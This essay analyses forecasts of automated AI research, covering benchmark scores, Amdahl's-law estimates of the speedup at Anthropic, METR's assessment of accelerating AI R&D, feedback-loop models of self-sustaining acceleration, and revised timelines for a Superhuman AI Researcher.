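The top score on PostTrainBench rose from 9.9% to 27.9% over a few generations of models, so the weakest step in forecasting from these results is the claim that agents won't soon overcome their current limits. A single score is compatible with very different dates for automated AI research.

Suppose agents now produce 15% of the gain of a good paper. If that share doubles every year, they will match the paper in mid-2029. If it rises by 15 points a year, they will match it in mid-2032. Epoch has run its test on only one paper, with models released within a few months of each other, so we can't tell from its results which projection is right.

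### One good method among a thousand attempts

Average scores may also be the wrong measure, because a company can discard failed attempts and use each successful change in every later training run. Suppose one attempt in 100 finds a change that makes training 5% more efficient. A thousand attempts would find about ten such changes, which together would make training 63% more efficient if their effects multiply.

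A low average does not prove that agents are useless, because people can run many attempts and keep the best one. But extra attempts may not produce anything much better. Even the best of 29 attempts on each AI4AI-Bench task closed only 27% of the gap to the best-known method on average.

The company also has to find out which ten changes work. If its small-scale test wrongly passes 5% of the useless changes, about 50 of them will pass along with the ten good ones. The company then has to test all 60 on a larger model. If a large test takes 100 times as much compute as a small one, these tests will take six times as much compute as the original thousand attempts.

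Skipping the large tests would be risky, because a method's value can depend on the model's size. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms made pre-training 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of the largest models. Some good methods must therefore show much of their benefit only in large runs, where an agent can make only a few attempts. Cunningham and Shetty expect pre-training to be hard for agents partly for this reason. They expect agents to do better at improving prompts and harnesses, where testing an idea takes very little compute.

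A fixed metric also removes some of the hardest work in research, such as deciding what would count as evidence. In the two shadow evaluations, where agents had to decide this for themselves, they gave up on ideas too early and the reviewers rejected both papers. An agent could close the whole gap on AI4AI-Bench and still be unable to run a research project. Scores on fixed-metric tasks, whether low or high, don't show how close automated AI research is.

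### How a forecast turns ability into speed

To predict how fast research will go, a forecaster has to convert what agents can do into time saved. The simplest conversion is Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / (1 − share of the time removed)

If the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" took no time, the research would go 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require removing half of the research time, and a tenfold speedup would require removing 90%.

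But the speedup of 1.35 assumes that the work Claude leads used to take 26% of people's time and now takes none. A person still has to write the prompt and check the result. If that takes a fifth of the time the work used to take, the speedup falls to 1.26. Claude may also lead mostly short tasks. If the 26% is a count of tasks, and those tasks used to take half as long as the others, they made up only 15% of the time. Removing them completely would make research 1.18 times as fast.

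The 1.35 could also be too low, because Claude helps with most of the remaining work. If it halved the time for another 64% of the work, research would go about 2.1 times as fast, even including the time for checking.

All of these figures count only people's time. A researcher whose training run takes three days has to wait three days, however quickly Claude wrote the code. This may help explain the gap between what Anthropic's staff report and how fast its models improve. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's figures imply that AI has made the company's progress only about 1.7 times as fast. If the staff estimate were accurate, Amdahl's law would imply that the 12-fold speedup applied to just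 45% of the research process. The estimate comes from informal Slack polls, which METR regards as very weak evidence, so it is probably too high.

### How solid is the doubling at Anthropic?

Forecasters have revised their dates since October mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup is based on how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but it only tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI.

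Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speedup of 1.9 times changes to between 1.1 and 2.9 times depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold speedup, then AI alone made progress about 1.3 times as fast, compared with 1.7 times for a 1.9-fold speedup.

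Infobae lists further reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement. Earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for its model Haiku 5.5 because METR included unreleased models.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic says the evidence could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the public now has to rely on METR's judgment. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic saying the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, since even the lowest estimate of the speedup is above 1. It is far less certain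 how much of the speedup AI caused, and the forecasts are very sensitive to that number.

### When a speedup feeds on itself

A company that permanently works 1.7 times as fast makes 17 years of progress in ten years. For research to keep getting faster, each improvement has to speed up the search for the next one by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up even if nobody adds people or chips. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others use it only for explosive or fully autonomous growth (METR, 2026).

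Their model follows a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if:

return to research × research effort per unit of capability × capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less compute to train a model to a given level of performance. Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%.

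Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The unknown is how much each additional point increases research effort.

The loop just sustains itself if each point adds about 15% to research effort. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points, which at that rate increases research effort by about 1%, just enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency. If a point adds more than 15%, each round of gains is larger than the last, and if it adds less, the gains shrink toward zero.

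To estimate how much each point actually adds to researchers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave researchers no benefit with the first model and made them four times as productive with the second, each point added about 9%, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and they consider it very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it is getting stronger.

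That conclusion is fragile. A newer estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold, which lowers the threshold to about 7% and puts the 9% above it. But research inputs may also be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs now quadruple each year while efficiency still triples, the threshold rises to about 19%.

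METR later estimated that AI made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast while the company's models gained at least 16 points, which allows another rough check. If speed is proportional to research effort, that's about 3% more effort per point. The true figure is probably higher, because growth in training compute didn't accelerate and the whole speedup must have come from algorithms. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, which implies about 6% per point. These are averages over the whole period, so the most recent points may have added more.

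### Why an acceleration could stop

A loop that is strong enough today can weaken later. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, agents can at most double its speed. Gains are also limited when agents can improve only one part of a system. If two parts of training each use half of the compute, making one part ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and further work on that part can't raise the saving above 50%. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

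Progress could also remain narrow. Agents might get very good at optimising algorithms, where results are easy to check, without getting much better at most other useful work. But feedback loops push towards broader progress, since more capable AI earns money that companies can spend on chips and data.

METR finds none of the evidence for these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In its investigation of Anthropic, it saw no serious bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

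### Jumps instead of a steady acceleration

Economists usually assume that AI makes each researcher more productive or supplies additional researchers. Under either assumption, a better AI model permanently raises the pace of research. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, each new AI model instead quickly finds the improvements within its reach and then runs out, so progress jumps when an AI model arrives and slows down again until the next one.

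A company should therefore spend money on agents first and switch back to people later. Suppose that agents can find 30% of all possible improvements, and that they find those improvements ten times as fast as people do for the same money. By Cunningham and Shetty's formula, the company should switch once the agents have found about 74% of the improvements they can reach. The switch comes quickly because, according to *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026), for most tasks agents either cost less than a person or can't do the task at all.

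The jumps can still become a self-sustaining acceleration if the improvements each model finds extend the next model's reach far enough. Suppose the last model's reach grew by 10 percentage points, which yielded 12% of all possible improvements, and each 1% adds 0.9 points to the next model's reach. The next model's reach then grows by 10.8 points, and the jumps get bigger. If those 10 points had yielded only 10% of all possible improvements, the next model's reach would grow by 9 points, and the jumps would shrink.

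Nobody has measured these numbers for AI research, but the benchmark results help show what they depend on. Agents are good at combining known techniques and rarely invent new ones. They could make a lot of progress if companies still have many known techniques left to combine, but they could soon run out of improvements if the next large gains need inventions like the optimizer Muon, unless newer models learn to invent.

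### Too many researchers at once

Even after full automation, a million AI researchers wouldn't necessarily make progress a thousand times as fast as a thousand would. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling a factory's inputs can at least double its output, but doubling the number of research teams may not double the number of discoveries, because two teams can discover the same algorithm.

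Some steps also have to happen in order. If a research programme needs 20 rounds of experiments, each planned from the results of the last, and each round takes a week, the programme takes 20 weeks however many agents work on it. Faster chips would shorten the rounds.

Trammell's argument depends on how quickly we get better at dividing and combining research. If this ability improves as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual predictions of explosive progress hold. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technology as a whole, explosive progress takes longer. If it improves more slowly than the technology, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

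Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share all their notes. But copies of one model tend to think alike. Nearly all the models behind the NanoGPT agents arrived at the same successful ideas, which supports this worry. Trammell thinks training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed time to see when additional agents mostly duplicate work. The closest existing evidence is from AIRA2, in which eight processors without a shared pool of solutions did only slightly better after 72 hours than one processor with a pool. AIRA2 tested eight processors on Kaggle contests, so its result is weak evidence about a million researchers.

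### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made the largest detailed revision after METR's report. It forecasts when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, which it defines roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now think it will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

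This milestone is more demanding than the one the group used to emphasise. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerned the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder was mid-2028.

The November forecast draws on several methods. "Research taste" is the ability to choose good ideas and experiments.

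| What the method extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research is | Late 2027 |
| The growing research benefit of each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold speedup from AI | February 2027 |

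These dates come from methods that share much of their evidence, so their agreement gives less support than agreement between independent methods would. Most of the shared evidence comes from inside Anthropic, and some of it consists of staff estimates or ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The February 2027 date comes from running the group's existing model many times and keeping only the runs that match METR's figures. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Lifland and colleagues mostly respond by asking what was wrong with the model. That is sensible, but a result this surprising is also a reason to doubt the measurement, especially when other analyses of the same data give a much smaller speedup. If Lifland and colleagues also keep only runs in which AI's contribution was just 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date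 moves later. They published quickly and say the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

### Later dates and lower odds

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks METR's report should have changed fewer minds, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. Others had expected much less acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

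Before the new evidence came out, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a later date using a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. It criticises the larger model for depending too heavily on whether the length of task agents can complete will grow faster than exponentially. Changing that one assumption could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

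In a pilot survey published in August 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. They defined this as a two-year period with as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in actual compute with gains from better algorithms. Eight experts gave a median probability of 20%, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, gave 8%.

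The survey is small and predates almost all the agents tested since, but respondents also estimated how certain results would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would stay almost the same at 20.5%. Scores above human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would change neither group's forecast much, since many respondents already expected those scores by 2027. On this view, even a perfect result on a benchmark with a fixed metric shouldn't move a forecast much.

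The experts said that a threefold speedup would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

OpenAI's target is to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, and the Indian Express reports that the company says it is making strong progress. OpenAI will presumably decide for itself whether it has succeeded, as it did with its research intern. A sharp drop in how often its staff have to rescue agents would be a more useful sign. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that some AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

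### Naam's dissent and the results that would change these forecasts

Influential forecasts imply that by next year AI working on its own should be able to complete tasks that take people years. Naam finds that OpenAI's agents fall far short of this, sees the same shortfall in data from Google, and argues that the gap between forecast and reality is widening.

His evidence is compatible with METR's. He looks at the length of tasks that agents at OpenAI and Google can complete reliably, while METR measured how fast models improve at Anthropic, where people and AI work together. Agents that fail often can still speed up a company's work if its staff catch the failures.

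Naam's measure is more relevant to a Superhuman AI Researcher, however, because a company that needs its researchers to catch failures can't do without them. If the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time rose from minutes to days, his argument would fail. If it barely increased while Anthropic's models kept improving at double speed, we should expect fast progress with people still involved.

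Outside researchers could test one claim from the AI Futures model. In the median simulated future that matches a 1.7-fold speedup, AI research taste already equalled that of a typical human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with agents that abandon good ideas after one weak experiment, but the shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models that it hasn't released. Repeating the evaluations with those models, on questions whose answers nobody has published, would show whether their judgment now matches a typical researcher's. The February 2027 date would be very hard to defend if the models still gave up too early, but if they produced papers that the original researchers accepted, the best current evidence for a later date would no longer hold.
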